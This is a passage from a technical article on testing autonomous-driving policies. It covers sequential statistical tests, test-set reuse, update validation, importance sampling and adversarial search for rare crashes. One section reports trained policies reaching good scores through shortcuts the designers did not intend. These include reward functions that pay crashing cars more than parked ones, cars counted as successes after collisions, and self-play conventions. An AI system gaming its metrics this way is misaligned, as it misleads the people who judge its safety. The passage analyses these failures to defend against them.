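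The pass boundary of 20 is 1 divided by 5%, which can be explained with a bet. A gambler starts with one dollar and bets against the claim that the policy is at the limit, at odds that are fair if the claim is true. Λ is the amount of money she has. If the claim is true, she has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 dollars, however long she plays and whenever she decides to quit. Statisticians call a test with this property anytime-valid. The team may check the results as often as it likes and extend the test without a new plan, as long as it passes the candidate only when Λ reaches 20.

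#### What the robot experiments found

The recent work on robot policies compares two policies with each other instead of one policy with a limit. In Snyder and colleagues' method, STEP, the evaluator sets a maximum number of trials, and the method works out in advance whether to stop at each possible pair of success counts. It spreads the 5% error allowance evenly over the trials. In a towel-folding task on a real robot, an early version of a policy succeeded in 56% of 50 trials and a later version in 92%. STEP would have stopped after 19 to 23 trials per policy, depending on the maximum. When two policies placed a carrot on a plate in 68% and 76% of 100 trials, STEP reached no decision. Snyder and colleagues estimate that a gap of that size requires a maximum of about 500 trials, roughly ten times what is usual in robotics.

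The simulated cube-stacking task is the STEP experiment closest to the problem of rare crashes. One policy never succeeded and the other succeeded 3% of the time. STEP needed 225 trials per policy to tell them apart with a 1% false-positive limit, while two earlier sequential methods needed 329 and 417. Across the experiments, STEP needed up to 32% fewer trials than such methods.

A success-or-failure score discards information, since a robot that finishes 90% of a task counts the same as one that never moves. Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, therefore developed N-SCORE, an anytime-valid test for graded scores. The evidence starts at 1, and after each pair of trials the evaluator multiplies it by

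1 + ξ × (new policy's score − old policy's score)

where scores run from 0 to 1 and ξ is a stake between 0 and 1 that the method chooses from earlier trials. The evaluator declares the new policy better when the product reaches 1/α, or 20 for a 5% limit. On five simulated tasks with a planned total of 2,000 trials, N-SCORE with partial credit needed 598, while STEP with success or failure needed 1,280. On real robots the figures were 286 and 376 out of a planned 500. Two of the ten tasks remained undecided even with graded scores.

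#### What carries over to rare crashes

The statistical guarantee carries over to driving, but the test needs far more data. Suppose one driving policy has one injury crash per million miles and another has half as many. An open-ended likelihood-ratio test would need about 55 crashes between them to establish which is better, or some 37 million miles for each. Even with a clean record, no sequential test can pass a policy before 3.0 million miles, the distance the zero-event rule requires. Sequential tests reduce the miles needed mostly by rejecting poor candidates early and by removing the need to guess the right test length in advance.

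Graded scores would help a driving team in the same way if the team measured near misses or hard braking, which are far more common than injury crashes. The test would then show that a candidate brakes hard less often, but a claim about crashes would still depend on how often hard braking leads to a crash, as with the unjustified braking in the ISO example.

All these methods also assume that trials are independent and come from the same mix of situations throughout. A team that runs its highway scenarios first and its city scenarios last could stop early with a pass based only on highways. It should shuffle the scenarios before it starts.

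Anytime-valid tests often need more data than a fixed test to detect the same improvement. In an example from *Predicting fixed-sample test decisions enables anytime-valid inference* (Holmes and Walker, 2026), a fixed test detected a real effect 90% of the time, while a common anytime-valid test detected it only 44% of the time. The paper's method detected it 91% of the time, with a maximum sample about 2% larger than the fixed test's. At each look, the method calculates the probability that the planned test would reject the claim under test if that claim were true for all the remaining data. If the probability is high enough, the experiment can stop.

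The method suits long simulated tests. Suppose a team plans 100 million miles with 83 crashes allowed and has had 30 crashes after 60 million miles, which is typical for a policy with half the limit rate. Even a policy exactly at the limit would have a 98% chance of having no more than the 53 crashes still allowed over the remaining miles. If the team's rule is to stop with a pass whenever this chance reaches 95%, the overall chance of a false pass is at most 4.9%. The team can stop a failing test at the 84th crash without any correction, because more driving can't change the result. A policy with twice the limit rate reaches that point after about 42 million miles.

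Ranking many candidates raises the same problem, since 15 policies make 105 pairs to compare. *AnyRank* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2026) splits the allowed error among the pairs and, once a pair is decided, passes its share to the others. With four robot policies, this took about half as many real-world trials as a split that didn't reassign shares. Evaluators can also use simulated results to decide which pairs get larger shares. When the simulated results had almost no correlation with the real ones (0.05), the guarantee still held and the number of trials was about the same as without simulation. When the correlation was 0.89, the number of trials fell only slightly, from 204 to 195. A poor simulation doesn't invalidate the guarantee because it affects only how the allowed error is split, and the conclusion is based entirely on real trials. A driving team could use its simulator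 in the same way to choose which candidates to test on the road.

### Reusing the same scenarios

So far each test has used fresh miles. In practice, teams build a library of difficult scenarios and run every candidate through it. A held-out test set stays useful only while the team keeps it out of training and tuning. Once the team trains on failures from that set, the score partly measures how closely training has fitted the policy to those scenarios.

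In an invented example, a policy fails 20 of 1,000 held-out scenarios, and the team trains on those 20 until the policy passes all 1,000. The zero-event rule would then put the failure rate below 0.3%. If half of the repairs work only for the exact scenarios in the set, the policy still fails about 1% of new scenarios.

Information can also leak without any training on the test set. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, generated 20,000 records with 10,000 random attributes and assigned each record a random label, so that no method could predict the labels better than a coin toss. They used half of the records for training and held out the other half. Their simulated analyst kept the attributes that seemed to correlate with the label in both halves and combined the 500 strongest. The resulting classifier scored over 63% on the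 held-out half, although its true accuracy was 50%, because the held-out records had helped to choose its attributes.

Dwork and colleagues' remedy is a reusable holdout, which lets the analyst query the held-out data only through a program. For each query, the program compares the scores on the training data and the held-out data. If the two are close, it returns only the training score. If they differ by more than a set tolerance, it returns the held-out score with random noise added and deducts one from a budget. When the budget is used up, it stops answering. The analyst learns too little about the held-out records to tailor a model to them. In the experiment with random labels, this prevented the false result.

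The tolerance in that experiment was four percentage points, which is too coarse for a policy that fails in 0.01% of situations. The held-out set needs to grow with the inverse square of the tolerance, so a tolerance of 0.01 percentage points would take hundreds of millions of scenarios. A second method in the same paper, SparseValidate, fits a release threshold better. It returns only yes or no, and its guarantee depends on how many different sequences of answers the analyst could have received.

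A team that stops at its first pass can see only one sequence of results before that pass, a row of failures, so it learns nothing about the sealed scenarios except that its earlier candidates failed. It can test 20 candidates on the same sealed 6.0 million miles, and the guarantee still holds if it divides the 5% by 20. If the keeper of the set also reports which of ten scenario types caused each failure, there are 10^19 possible sequences before the 20th test, and the guarantee is worthless. The engineers need such details to fix the policy, so they need a separate development set that they can examine freely.

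The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) recommends keeping several test sets and, after each round of evaluation, using the old one only for development. For driving, this means the team needs a steady supply of new scenarios, collected or generated without regard to how well the current policy handles them.

#### How large the effect has been in practice

In theory, reusing a test set can inflate scores a lot. *The Benchmark Lottery* (2021) gives the worst case for a designer who sees every earlier score before building the next model. After i models have been tested on N examples, the score can be too high by an amount on the order of √(i/N), or about ten percentage points for 100 models and 10,000 examples. If the designer fixed all 100 models before seeing any score, the error would be about two points.

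Experiments have mostly found much smaller effects. In *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (2018), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues collected new images for a benchmark that researchers had reused for years. Many models' accuracy fell by 4% to 10% on the new images. Newer models lost less accuracy than older ones, although their designers had had more chances to adapt to the old test. Recht and colleagues concluded that small differences between the old and new images were a more likely cause of the drop than reuse. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) found the same pattern on a larger benchmark, and the ranking of the models barely changed. A study of about a hundred Kaggle machine-learning competitions, summarized in *Rip van Winkle's Razor* (2021), also found little evidence of substantial overfitting to reused test sets.

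Fregonara and colleagues tested this effect by training 36,000 models on five image and language benchmarks. They chose training settings, such as the learning rate, once with a separate validation set and once with the test set itself. Choosing on the test set inflated the scores, but in 20 of the 24 combinations of model and benchmark in their main results, the inflation was smaller than the ordinary variation between runs. On one image benchmark, both methods picked an equally good model 48% of the time, nearly always the same one. The ranking of the models barely changed.

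These results are reassuring for a team that wants to know which of its candidates is better, but they are weaker support for a release threshold, which depends on the actual failure rate. An error of half a percentage point hardly matters for a classifier that is right 90% of the time, but it would hide nearly all the failures of a driving policy that fails in one situation out of 200.

The reassuring results also concern tuning, where the test set influences only a few settings. When Fregonara and colleagues trained models directly on the test data as a check, accuracy rose to between 98.9% and 100%. A driving team that adds its failed scenarios to the training set is doing something much closer to this than to tuning. The only reliable way to find out how much of an improvement comes from memorization is to run the old and new versions on scenarios that neither has seen. If the new version's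 advantage disappears there, it came from training on the test scenarios.

### What carries over to the next version

Under ISO 21448, as Betschinske and colleagues summarize it, developers must return to the specification and restart the process after a functional modification. Taken literally, this rule would require a full set of new test miles for every update, even if the previous version had passed. Teams would like to count some of the miles from the previous version.

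Adding up the miles of successive versions doesn't show that the last one, which goes on the road, meets the limit, because the total limits only the average crash rate of all the versions. Suppose ten versions each drive 0.3 million miles, for a total of 3.0 million. If the first nine never have an injury crash and the tenth has them at three times the limit, there is still a 41% chance that all ten will have a clean record.

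A better argument is that the new version is no worse than the previous one. Littlewood, Strigini, Zhao and colleagues have studied this kind of reasoning in Bayesian terms. In its simplest form, the new version can exceed the limit only if the old one did or if the new one is worse than the old, so

P(new above limit) ≤ P(old above limit) + P(new worse than old)

If a team is 95% sure that the old version meets the limit and 95% sure that the update made nothing worse overall, it can be at least 90% sure that the new version meets the limit. The doubts add up with each update, so after ten updates at 95% each, the guaranteed minimum is only 45%. At 99% each, it is 85%. The team's true confidence may be higher, but it would need more evidence to justify that.

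The inequality uses probabilities about the policy itself, so a 95% confidence level from the zero-event rule can't replace the first term. To get those probabilities, the team needs a prior, with the difficulties that involves. Both versions must also be evaluated under the same operational profile. An update that lets the car drive at night may raise its average crash rate even if its daytime driving doesn't change.

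The weakest part is the claim that the new version is no worse, because engineers usually base it on tests of the fault they meant to fix. Suppose the old version has 0.5 injury crashes per million miles, of which 0.2 happen in left turns across traffic. The update eliminates those but makes the car brake late for cyclists, which adds 0.4 injury crashes per million miles. The new version passes every left-turn test, but its total rate rises to 0.7. However many miles the old version drove, they provide no evidence about the new fault, because the old version didn't have it.

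Only miles driven by the new version can reveal such a fault, and a short test is likely to reveal only one that causes frequent crashes. Suppose the team thinks there is a 10% chance that the update added a fault. If the fault would cause two injury crashes per million miles, half a million miles without an injury crash reduce that chance to about 4%. If it would cause 0.5 per million miles, the same distance reduces the chance only to 8%, and three million miles without an injury crash reduce it to 2.4%.

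In simulation, the old and new versions can be compared directly on the same fresh scenarios. If the new version fails none of 100,000 situations that the old one handled, the team can claim with 95% confidence that new failures occur in fewer than 0.003% of such situations. If the car meets one such situation per mile, that still allows up to 30 new failures per million miles. Unless few of those failures would injure anyone, lowering the limit to one per million miles takes 3.0 million situations, about as much driving as testing the new version from scratch.

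## Experiments on trained policies: good scores without safe driving

The corrections for luck and repeated testing don't help when a policy reaches its threshold by driving in a way nobody wanted. Training makes this more likely, because the algorithm keeps whatever behavior raises the score, including behavior the designers never considered.

### Trading collisions for progress

Suppose a team rewards a policy with one point per kilometer and takes away 100 points per collision. A parked car scores zero. A car that collides once every d kilometers averages 1 − 100/d points per kilometer, so driving scores higher than staying parked whenever d is above 100. The team would have to take away 800,000 points per collision to raise that break-even distance to 800,000 km, the American figure for distance per police-reported crash.

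Training continues past the break-even point because the algorithm also compares ways of driving with each other. A policy that averages 30 km/h and never collides earns 30 points an hour. One that averages 40 km/h and collides every 11 hours, or every 440 km, scores higher, with 40 − 9.1, or about 31 points an hour.

In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) applied this kind of test to published reward functions. They reviewed 19 publications on driving policies trained by trial and error and examined ten in depth. For the nine that allowed the calculation, they compared the reward for a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with the reward for a car that stays parked. The car that crashed received the higher reward under seven of the nine reward functions.

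They then added a third outcome, a completed trip, and calculated how often trips could end in a crash before parking became the better choice. If p is the share of successful trips at which driving and parking earn the same, then

km per collision = (p / (1 − p) + 0.5) × trip length

With the invented reward above and a trip of 10 km, a completed trip earns 10 points and a crash halfway costs 95 on balance. Break-even is at 9.5 completed trips per crash, and the formula gives 100 km again. None of the nine reward functions required safer driving than Knox and colleagues' rough estimate for drunk American 16- and 17-year-olds. Even the strictest favored driving over parking for a policy that crashed 2,000 times as often as those teenagers. (One of the nine came from a racing game, where real-world standards don't apply.)

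Such small penalties have a practical purpose, because an untrained policy crashes constantly and a heavy penalty can teach it not to move at all. *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play*, a 2025 study in the simulator GPUDrive, warns that cars may freeze in this way. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a small penalty and raising it to its proper value as the driving improves.

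Recent rewards are still lenient by this test. The GPUDrive study gives 1 point for reaching a goal and subtracts 0.75 for a collision, so a car that hits something once on the way to its goal earns 0.25, more than a parked car does. Sisask and colleagues subtract up to 2 points for hitting another vehicle at 36 km/h. Their policy earns that back by reaching eight waypoints, which takes about 40 seconds at the speed limit.

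A policy trained with a lenient reward may still rarely crash. Avoiding a collision usually delays the car by only a second or two, so even a small penalty makes it worthwhile. Sisask and colleagues took most of their reward terms from Gigaflow, whose policy drove millions of simulated kilometers between incidents. The size of the penalty matters when driving safely means a long delay, for instance when a car has to wait for a gap in traffic. Total reward is also a poor release metric, because a faster policy that crashes can outscore a slower one that doesn't.

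Knox and colleagues found that designers in 13 of the 19 publications also rewarded habits they associate with good driving, for example by rewarding the car for keeping to the center of the lane or penalizing it for changing lanes. A lane-change penalty discourages the car from moving over to give an erratic pedestrian more room. All eight research groups that described their process had adjusted the reward by trial and error until the driving looked satisfactory. This is another form of selection among candidates, and it adds the risk that the reward works only in the situations the designers happened to watch.

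### Self-play and the 17.5-year record

The most impressive simulated record comes from *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner et al., 2025), which introduced Gigaflow. Its policy was trained on 1.6 billion km of simulated driving without any human data, and reportedly averaged 17.5 years of continuous driving between incidents. That is about 153,000 hours, so the reported distance of just over 3 million km between incidents implies an average speed of about 20 km/h.

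The figure counted only collisions and departures from the road, so the copies of the policy that made up the traffic could run red lights or take each other's right of way without affecting it. *SHRED* (2026), which describes a rival system, adds that Gigaflow used one policy and the same vehicle dynamics for cars, pedestrians and cyclists. *TerraZero* (2026) points out that Gigaflow's maps were entirely synthetic. In the CARLA tests, Gigaflow's policy received the true positions of other road users, so it never had to recognize them in camera images.

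Copies of one policy can also develop conventions that people don't share. Sisask and colleagues built 63 scenarios in which one car approaches on a main road and another on a side road with a stop line. There were no collisions, but in 59% of cases the car on the main road gave way to the one that should have waited. Hiding the stop lines from the policy changed its behavior in only one scenario. The policy scores perfectly on a collision count, but a human driver on the main road would expect the other car to stop. *SPACeR* (2025) describes this divergence from human behavior as one of the main challenges for putting self-play policies on the road.

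*Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the choice of traffic matters by letting different planners drive among different kinds of traffic in 1,000 difficult scenes from Waymo's recordings. A scene scores zero if the car causes a collision, leaves the road or misses its goal. Otherwise it scores up to 100 for comfort and lane keeping.

| Planner | Among copies of the self-play policy | Among cars following a simple rule | Among cautious self-play drivers | Among replayed recordings |
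|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play policy | 59.5 | 46.7 | 44.3 | 38.8 |
| PDM, a rule-based planner | 29.1 | 24.0 | 16.5 | 20.6 |
| IDM, the simple rule itself | 20.5 | 15.1 | 12.4 | 12.1 |

Distelzweig and colleagues conclude that self-play policies overfit to the opponents they trained against. That seems to be only part of the explanation, because in their results the two rule-based planners, which had no training opponents, also did worse once the copies were gone. From the first column to the second, the self-play policy's score fell by 22%, PDM's by 17% and IDM's by 27%. The copies seem to be easier traffic for any planner. Either way, a policy's record among its own copies probably overstates how well it drives among others.

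Gigaflow's policy collided in 0.43% of scenes on Waymax, a benchmark built from Waymo's recordings, according to Sisask and colleagues. The scenes last about nine seconds, so it collided roughly once every 35 minutes, compared with one incident every 17.5 years when it drove among copies of itself. Most of this difference may come from the benchmark. The human drivers' recorded paths produce collisions in 0.61% of the scenes, and in a fifth of the 56 failures that the Tartu team watched, another vehicle had appeared in front of or inside its car. With so many spurious collisions, the benchmark can't confirm or refute the 17.5-year figure.

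It also isn't clear that self-play produces better policies than training one car at a time. *DriveZero* (2026) compared the two in six closed-loop evaluations and found no consistent advantage for self-play, although the self-play versions had twice as many training updates.

### Short scenes and nearby goals

The GPUDrive study reports that 99.81% of cars reached their goals in 10,000 unseen scenes, while 0.44% collided and 0.31% left the road. The scenes contain no pedestrians, cyclists or traffic lights, and each lasts nine seconds. At that rate, a car would collide about once every 34 minutes. The study gives about 30 minutes and calls it well below human ability. Because many cars share each scene, about 9% of scenes contained at least one failure.

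Several details of the measurement make the percentages look better. Some cars start so close to their goals that they hardly have to move. Without them, the figures are 99.40% for reaching goals, 0.5% for collisions and 0.6% for leaving the road. A car also disappears when it reaches its goal, so it can no longer hit anyone and the road is emptier for the rest.

A collision doesn't end the scene, so a car that collides can still reach its goal and count as a success. In the published results, 0.19% of cars missed their goals, including 0.14% that had neither collided nor left the road. That leaves only 0.05% that missed their goals after colliding or leaving the road. At least 0.44% of cars did one or the other, so nearly nine out of ten of those must have reached their goals anyway, and a threshold on the goal rate would miss them.

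*Scaling Curriculum Learning For Autonomous Driving* (Koprulu, Paz and colleagues, 2026) describes another artifact in the same simulator, GPUDrive, which takes each car's last recorded position as its goal. Waymo withholds all but 11 time steps, each a tenth of a second, of every recording in the public test set, because other researchers use it for a prediction contest. In those scenes, the goal is only about one second of driving away, so the car has far less time to collide. A policy that collides once every 30 minutes would do so in 0.5% of nine-second drives but only 0.06% of one-second drives, so it would look nine times safer without driving any differently.

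The artifact probably doesn't affect the GPUDrive study's main results. According to a caption in the study, the unseen scenes came from the validation set, whose recordings are complete. The collision rate in those scenes was also slightly higher than the 0.38% in the training scenes, and one-second drives should have produced a much lower rate. Anyone comparing two published collision rates from this simulator still has to check which set each one used.

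Rare situations are also hard to see in such averages. The GPUDrive study moved the goals behind the cars in 13 scenes. The share of cars reaching them fell from 100% to 53.5%, and 10% collided. After 15 minutes of training on those 13 scenes, the policy reached every goal.

### Fixed recordings and closed-loop results

Replay tests such as NAVSIM become less useful as a first filter when developers train toward their scores. In *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026), the best result on the newer NAVSIM-v2, 54.7, came from a network whose developers had chosen training examples that scored well on that metric. The study's own version of the network learned from a Gigaflow-style teacher, without a NAVSIM objective, and scored lower, but this result alone doesn't show which of the two drives better.

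The study also used HUGSIM, a closed-loop simulator that reconstructs real scenes from camera recordings, to compare three ways of training a network. In behavior cloning, the network learns to copy fixed demonstrations. In the other two, the network drives, and when its own driving leads to trouble, a teacher policy shows what it should have done. One of these trains with a single learning car, and the other, self-play, with more than one. Self-play scored 14.6 points higher than cloning and 3.1 points higher than the single-car version. In one example, the self-play network brakes when a car ahead slows to a stop, then goes around it. The cloned network never learned to do this because the moments before such a stop are rare in its training data.

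Similarity to recorded driving can overstate or understate a policy's safety. According to the GPUDrive study, the two best entries in Waymo's 2024 contest for realistic simulated traffic collided in 5% to 6% of scenarios and left the road in 6% to 12%. The people in the recordings almost never did either. A contest entry can closely match human speeds and distances most of the time and still fail in the few moments that matter for safety. Gigaflow's policy, by contrast, was on average 5.87 meters from the human driver's recorded position on Waymax, yet it collided less often than the recorded paths did. A metric based on distance from the recording would penalize it for choosing a different but acceptable path or speed.

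Even two measures of realism can disagree. Koprulu and colleagues trained policies on scenes chosen for how much the policy could still learn from them. In the test scenes, these policies reached a 99% success rate up to a billion training steps earlier than policies trained on random scenes. They also stayed somewhat closer to the recorded paths. But they scored between 0.63 and 0.66 on Waymo's overall realism measure, compared with 0.69 for random training. The largest drop was in the component that compares how often cars leave the road, which fell from 0.90 to as low as 0.69. The success rate did not reflect these drops in realism, because the reward covered only goals, collisions and leaving the road.

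A closed-loop test with easy scenes doesn't help much either. Distelzweig and colleagues found that a planner can get a competitive score on Val14, a widely used closed-loop test from the nuPlan benchmark, by just following the lane and checking for collisions. PDM, which works this way and can't change lanes, scored 64 out of 100 among rule-following cars in randomly chosen scenes, and 24 with the same kind of traffic in difficult scenes.

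### What the metrics are good for

Developers have good reasons to keep using simulated metrics. Simulation is fast. Gigaflow simulates 42 years of driving per hour on a single machine with eight graphics processors. At that speed, a policy with one incident every 17.5 simulated years would have 2.4 incidents per hour of computing, and the 96 events needed to estimate its rate to within 20% would take 40 hours. The tests are also repeatable, so engineers can replay and study a collision that an older version of the policy avoided. Developers can also use failures to identify which kinds of scenes to investigate. In the GPUDrive study, roundabouts made up 15% of the scenes with the highest collision rates.

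For these uses, the collision rate only has to get worse when the driving gets worse, whereas a release threshold depends on the rate's actual value. If the policy can improve the rate through a shortcut, the team should add a guard metric, which is a second measurement that gets worse when the policy takes that shortcut and has its own limit.

| Shortcut | Why the main metric looks good | Guard metric |
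|---|---|---|
| Parking or crawling | Few collisions per hour | Average speed and share of trips completed |
| Driving in circles | Distance keeps adding up | Progress along the planned route |
| Reaching the goal after a collision | The trip counts as a success | Share of trips completed without a collision or leaving the road |
| Finishing after a second or two | Little time in which to collide | Collisions per hour and per kilometer actually driven |
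| Passing a red light in the oncoming lane | The car never touches the stop line | Entries into the intersection on red, from any lane |
| Relying on others to give way | Copies of the policy always do | Results in several kinds of traffic, and hard braking by other cars |

Designers can rule out some shortcuts in the simulator itself. In *Pictura* (2026), a car that reaches its goal gets another immediately and keeps driving, and all goals lie on lanes, so the car gains nothing by cutting across other parts of the road. Koprulu and colleagues' stricter success rate excludes cars that collide or leave the road on the way to their goals. They used it to choose training scenes, but a team could also use it as a threshold.

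The CARLA results show why collision counts should be read alongside other measures. On one set of routes, the better Tartu policy hit other vehicles less than a third as often as Gigaflow's (0.02 against 0.07 on CARLA's scale), but it had 2.20 red-light violations on the same scale, against 0.01 for Gigaflow. Even allowing for the difference in red-light rules between the simulators, the lower collision count is not a good enough reason to prefer the Tartu policy.

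Combining everything into one score gives weaker protection than separate limits. Distelzweig and colleagues multiply their outcomes, so a collision the car causes, a departure from the road or a missed goal reduces the score for that scene to zero, however comfortable the ride. Comfort therefore can't offset a crash within one scene, but the benchmark then averages over all scenes. A policy that fails in 1% of scenes and scores 0.90 in the rest averages 0.891. One that fails in 3% and scores 0.92 in the rest averages 0.892, so slightly smoother driving gives it the higher score despite three times as many failures. Separate limits on failures and comfort would require the second policy to pass both. Requiring a candidate to pass several limits can't raise the chance of a false pass above that of the collision test alone, although it will reject more good candidates.

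A guard metric also becomes less useful once the team adds it to the reward, because training will then favor policies that get around it too. It is better to keep some guard metrics out of training and use them only for evaluation. These still cover only the shortcuts that someone has thought of, so the team also has to watch recordings, as the Tartu team did.

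## Searching for rare crashes in simulation

Nearly all simulated drives of a good candidate end without a crash, so the team learns little from each one. O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation*, give the number of runs that plain simulation needs. If each run fails with a small probability p, and the team wants to estimate p with a relative error of ε, it needs about

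N ≈ 1 / (p × ε²)

Estimating a failure probability of one in a million by random sampling, with a standard error of 10%, takes 100 million runs, of which about 100 fail. Being 95% confident that the estimate is within 10% takes 384 million runs. Under the zero-event rule, 3.0 million clean runs are enough to show that the probability is below one in a million, but not how far below.

### Importance sampling

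The team can save most of these runs by simulating dangerous situations more often than they occur on the road and then correcting for it. This is called importance sampling. Let P(x) be the probability of a particular drive x in real traffic and q(x) its probability in the test. The crash probability is the sum of P(x) over all drives that end in a crash, and multiplying and dividing each term by q(x) doesn't change it:

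p = Σ P(x) = Σ q(x) × P(x)/q(x)

The second sum is an average over drives from the test distribution, where each crash counts as its weight w(x) = P(x)/q(x) and every other drive counts as zero. The team estimates it by running n of these drives, adding up the weights of those that crashed, and dividing by n.

Suppose a car cuts in sharply in one drive out of 10,000, and the policy crashes in 1% of those drives and never otherwise. Its crash probability is one in a million per drive. If the team includes a sharp cut-in in half of all test drives, each crash has a weight of 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002. In 20,000 runs there are about 100 crashes, and the estimate is 100 × 0.0002 / 20,000, or one in a million. Plain simulation would need 5,000 times as many runs for the same precision.

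The estimate is correct on average as long as the test can produce every drive that could end in a crash, but a single estimate may still be badly wrong. Suppose the policy also crashes in one ordinary drive out of a million, which doubles its true crash probability. The 20,000 runs include 10,000 ordinary drives, and 99% of the time none of them crashes. The team then reports about one in a million, half the true figure, with a small error bar. In the other 1% of cases, an ordinary crash with a weight of 2 raises the estimate to about 100 in a million, which is why the average over many repetitions is still correct.

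O'Kelly and colleagues describe the ideal test distribution, which contains only drives that end in a crash, in proportion to how likely they are in real traffic. Every weight would then equal p, the probability of a crash, so one run would give the exact answer. Nobody can build this distribution without already knowing p, so in practice researchers try to learn an approximation.

Long drives make this harder, because a drive's weight is the product of the ratios at every time step. If a car changes lanes with probability 0.0001 per step in real traffic and 0.1 in the test, each step without a lane change multiplies the weight by 1.11. After 50 such steps, the weight is about 190. A few drives with huge weights can then dominate the estimate, so changing the traffic only at the moments that matter is better.

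### The experiments of 2018 and 2023

O'Kelly and colleagues simulated a tested car and five surrounding cars on a 2 km stretch of highway in California. They trained the surrounding cars to imitate drivers in public traffic recordings. They counted an event as dangerous if the time to collision, which is how long two vehicles would take to hit each other if they continued as they were, fell below a threshold. To learn the test distribution, they ran a batch of simulations, picked out the most dangerous 1%, shifted the distribution toward those, and repeated. The surrounding cars ended up boxing in the tested car, and the ones behind it drove 20% faster.

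The method produced 2 to 20 times as many dangerous events as the same number of ordinary simulation runs. It helped most with the rarest events. For an event that occurred about once in 80,000 runs, it reduced the standard error from 100,000 runs from 14 to 9 per million. It gave no gain for an event that occurred about once in 500 runs.

These comparisons leave out the 500,000 runs (100 rounds of 5,000) used to learn the distribution for this policy. If the team had used all 600,000 runs for plain simulation, the standard error for the rarest event would have been about 4.5 per million, half that of the learned distribution. The method is worthwhile when the team can use the distribution for many tests or learn it in few runs. For a second policy that drove from camera images, O'Kelly and colleagues used only 20,000 learning runs, and the method still produced up to 18 times as many dangerous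 events as plain simulation.

In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023) trained a neural network to decide when a surrounding car should make a dangerous move, and with what probability. They rewarded the network for making the crash estimate more precise. They also removed more than 99% of the time steps from the training, because most moments in a drive have no bearing on a crash and only add noise.

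On a simulated two-lane highway with drives of 400 meters, plain simulation needed 190 million drives to estimate the crash probability to within 30%. Feng and colleagues' method needed 91,000 on average, about 2,100 times fewer. The factor was about 940 for drives of 25 km, and about 1,000 for a second driving policy that the network had not trained against.

In the test traffic, 3.2 out of 1,000 drives ended in a crash, compared with 0.16 out of a million in natural traffic, so the raw crash rate is 20,000 times the natural one. The method reduced the number of drives needed by a factor of 2,100 rather than 20,000 because the crashes have different weights, and each therefore contributes less information than a crash in plain simulation. Plain simulation needs about 30 crashes to reach this precision, while the 91,000 drives in test traffic included about 290.

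Feng and colleagues checked their estimate against 234 million drives they had simulated in natural traffic, and the two results agreed. One variant of their training underestimated the crash rate. A team that uses importance sampling because plain simulation is too slow can't check the candidate this way, but it can check a deliberately worse policy that crashes often enough for plain simulation to measure.

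The researchers also put a real car on two test tracks and fed virtual traffic to its driving software, the open-source system Autoware. The crash-rate estimates reached the same precision after 156 tests on one track and 117 on the other. The researchers calculate that natural traffic would have required more than 20 million tests on each. The method varied only the other vehicles and the shape of the road, so the crash rates don't cover failures that depend on weather, road signs or temporary changes such as roadworks.

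### What later work has added

The estimate also depends on P(x), the model of real traffic. If sharp cut-ins are twice as common as the model assumes, the true crash rate in the example above is double the estimate, and more runs won't correct the error. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) therefore match their simulated traffic to crash statistics. Each simulated driver has a small chance of overlooking a nearby vehicle for a while. The team adjusts how often this happens and reruns the simulation until the mix of crash types is close to the real one.

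To choose which car should misbehave, they multiply the probability of each possible move by the chance that it would cause a crash. They estimate that chance with a model of a human driver in place of the tested policy. This works well when the policy has trouble in the same situations as people. If the policy fails in a situation that the human model handles easily, the test doesn't make that situation more frequent, so finding the failure takes as long as it would in plain simulation.

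The companion paper, Liu, Wang and colleagues' *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026), applies the framework to Autoware.Universe, a later version of the open-source system. Autoware.Universe had 3.01 crashes per 1,000 miles, about 1,000 times the human rate. The framework can evidently detect a poor system, but at that rate plain simulation would produce 100 crashes in about 33,000 miles. The result is therefore little evidence of how the method performs on a system about as safe as a human driver.

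Statisticians have also studied the problem of missed failures. *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability* (2025) uses a mixture of test distributions, which can cover several separate kinds of failure. The method was accurate in numerical examples with failure probabilities between one in 100 and one in 100,000. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) proposes an estimator with an error guarantee for a limited number of runs, whereas older theory often describes only what happens as the number of runs grows without limit.

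### Searches that find failures but give no rate

In adversarial search, an algorithm looks for conditions that make the policy fail. It doesn't have to reproduce real traffic or weight the results, so it can be very fast.

Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, tested the software of a commercial self-driving truck from Torc Robotics in a simulation where another vehicle cuts in front of the truck. They added errors to the truck's measurement of that vehicle's position. Random errors caused no collisions in 2,000 runs. They then used two search methods. Adaptive stress testing trains an adversary by trial and error to choose measurement errors that cause a collision. Diffusion-based failure sampling trains a generative model on the most dangerous runs so far and uses it to generate more.

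| Method | Runs | Runs with a collision | Computing cost per collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain simulation | 2,000 | 0% | – |
| Adaptive stress testing | 300 | 94.6% | $0.02 |
| Diffusion-based sampling | 300 | 3.1% | $0.52 |

The truck's software was the same in all three rows, so the percentages reflect how well the search worked, not the truck's crash rate. While Warner and colleagues were tuning the adversary, its success rate ranged from 3% to 100% depending on settings such as the learning rate. From the 2,000 plain runs, we can conclude with 95% confidence only that the collision probability is below 0.15% for this maneuver and this model of measurement error.

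A search method can also reach a high success rate by finding the same failure repeatedly. Adaptive stress testing tended to settle on one pattern of errors, while the diffusion method found more varied and more likely failures. Warner and colleagues classified five of the diffusion method's nine collisions as mistakes by the planning software and the other four as physically unavoidable. An engineer would want to fix those five mistakes even without knowing how often they would occur on the road.

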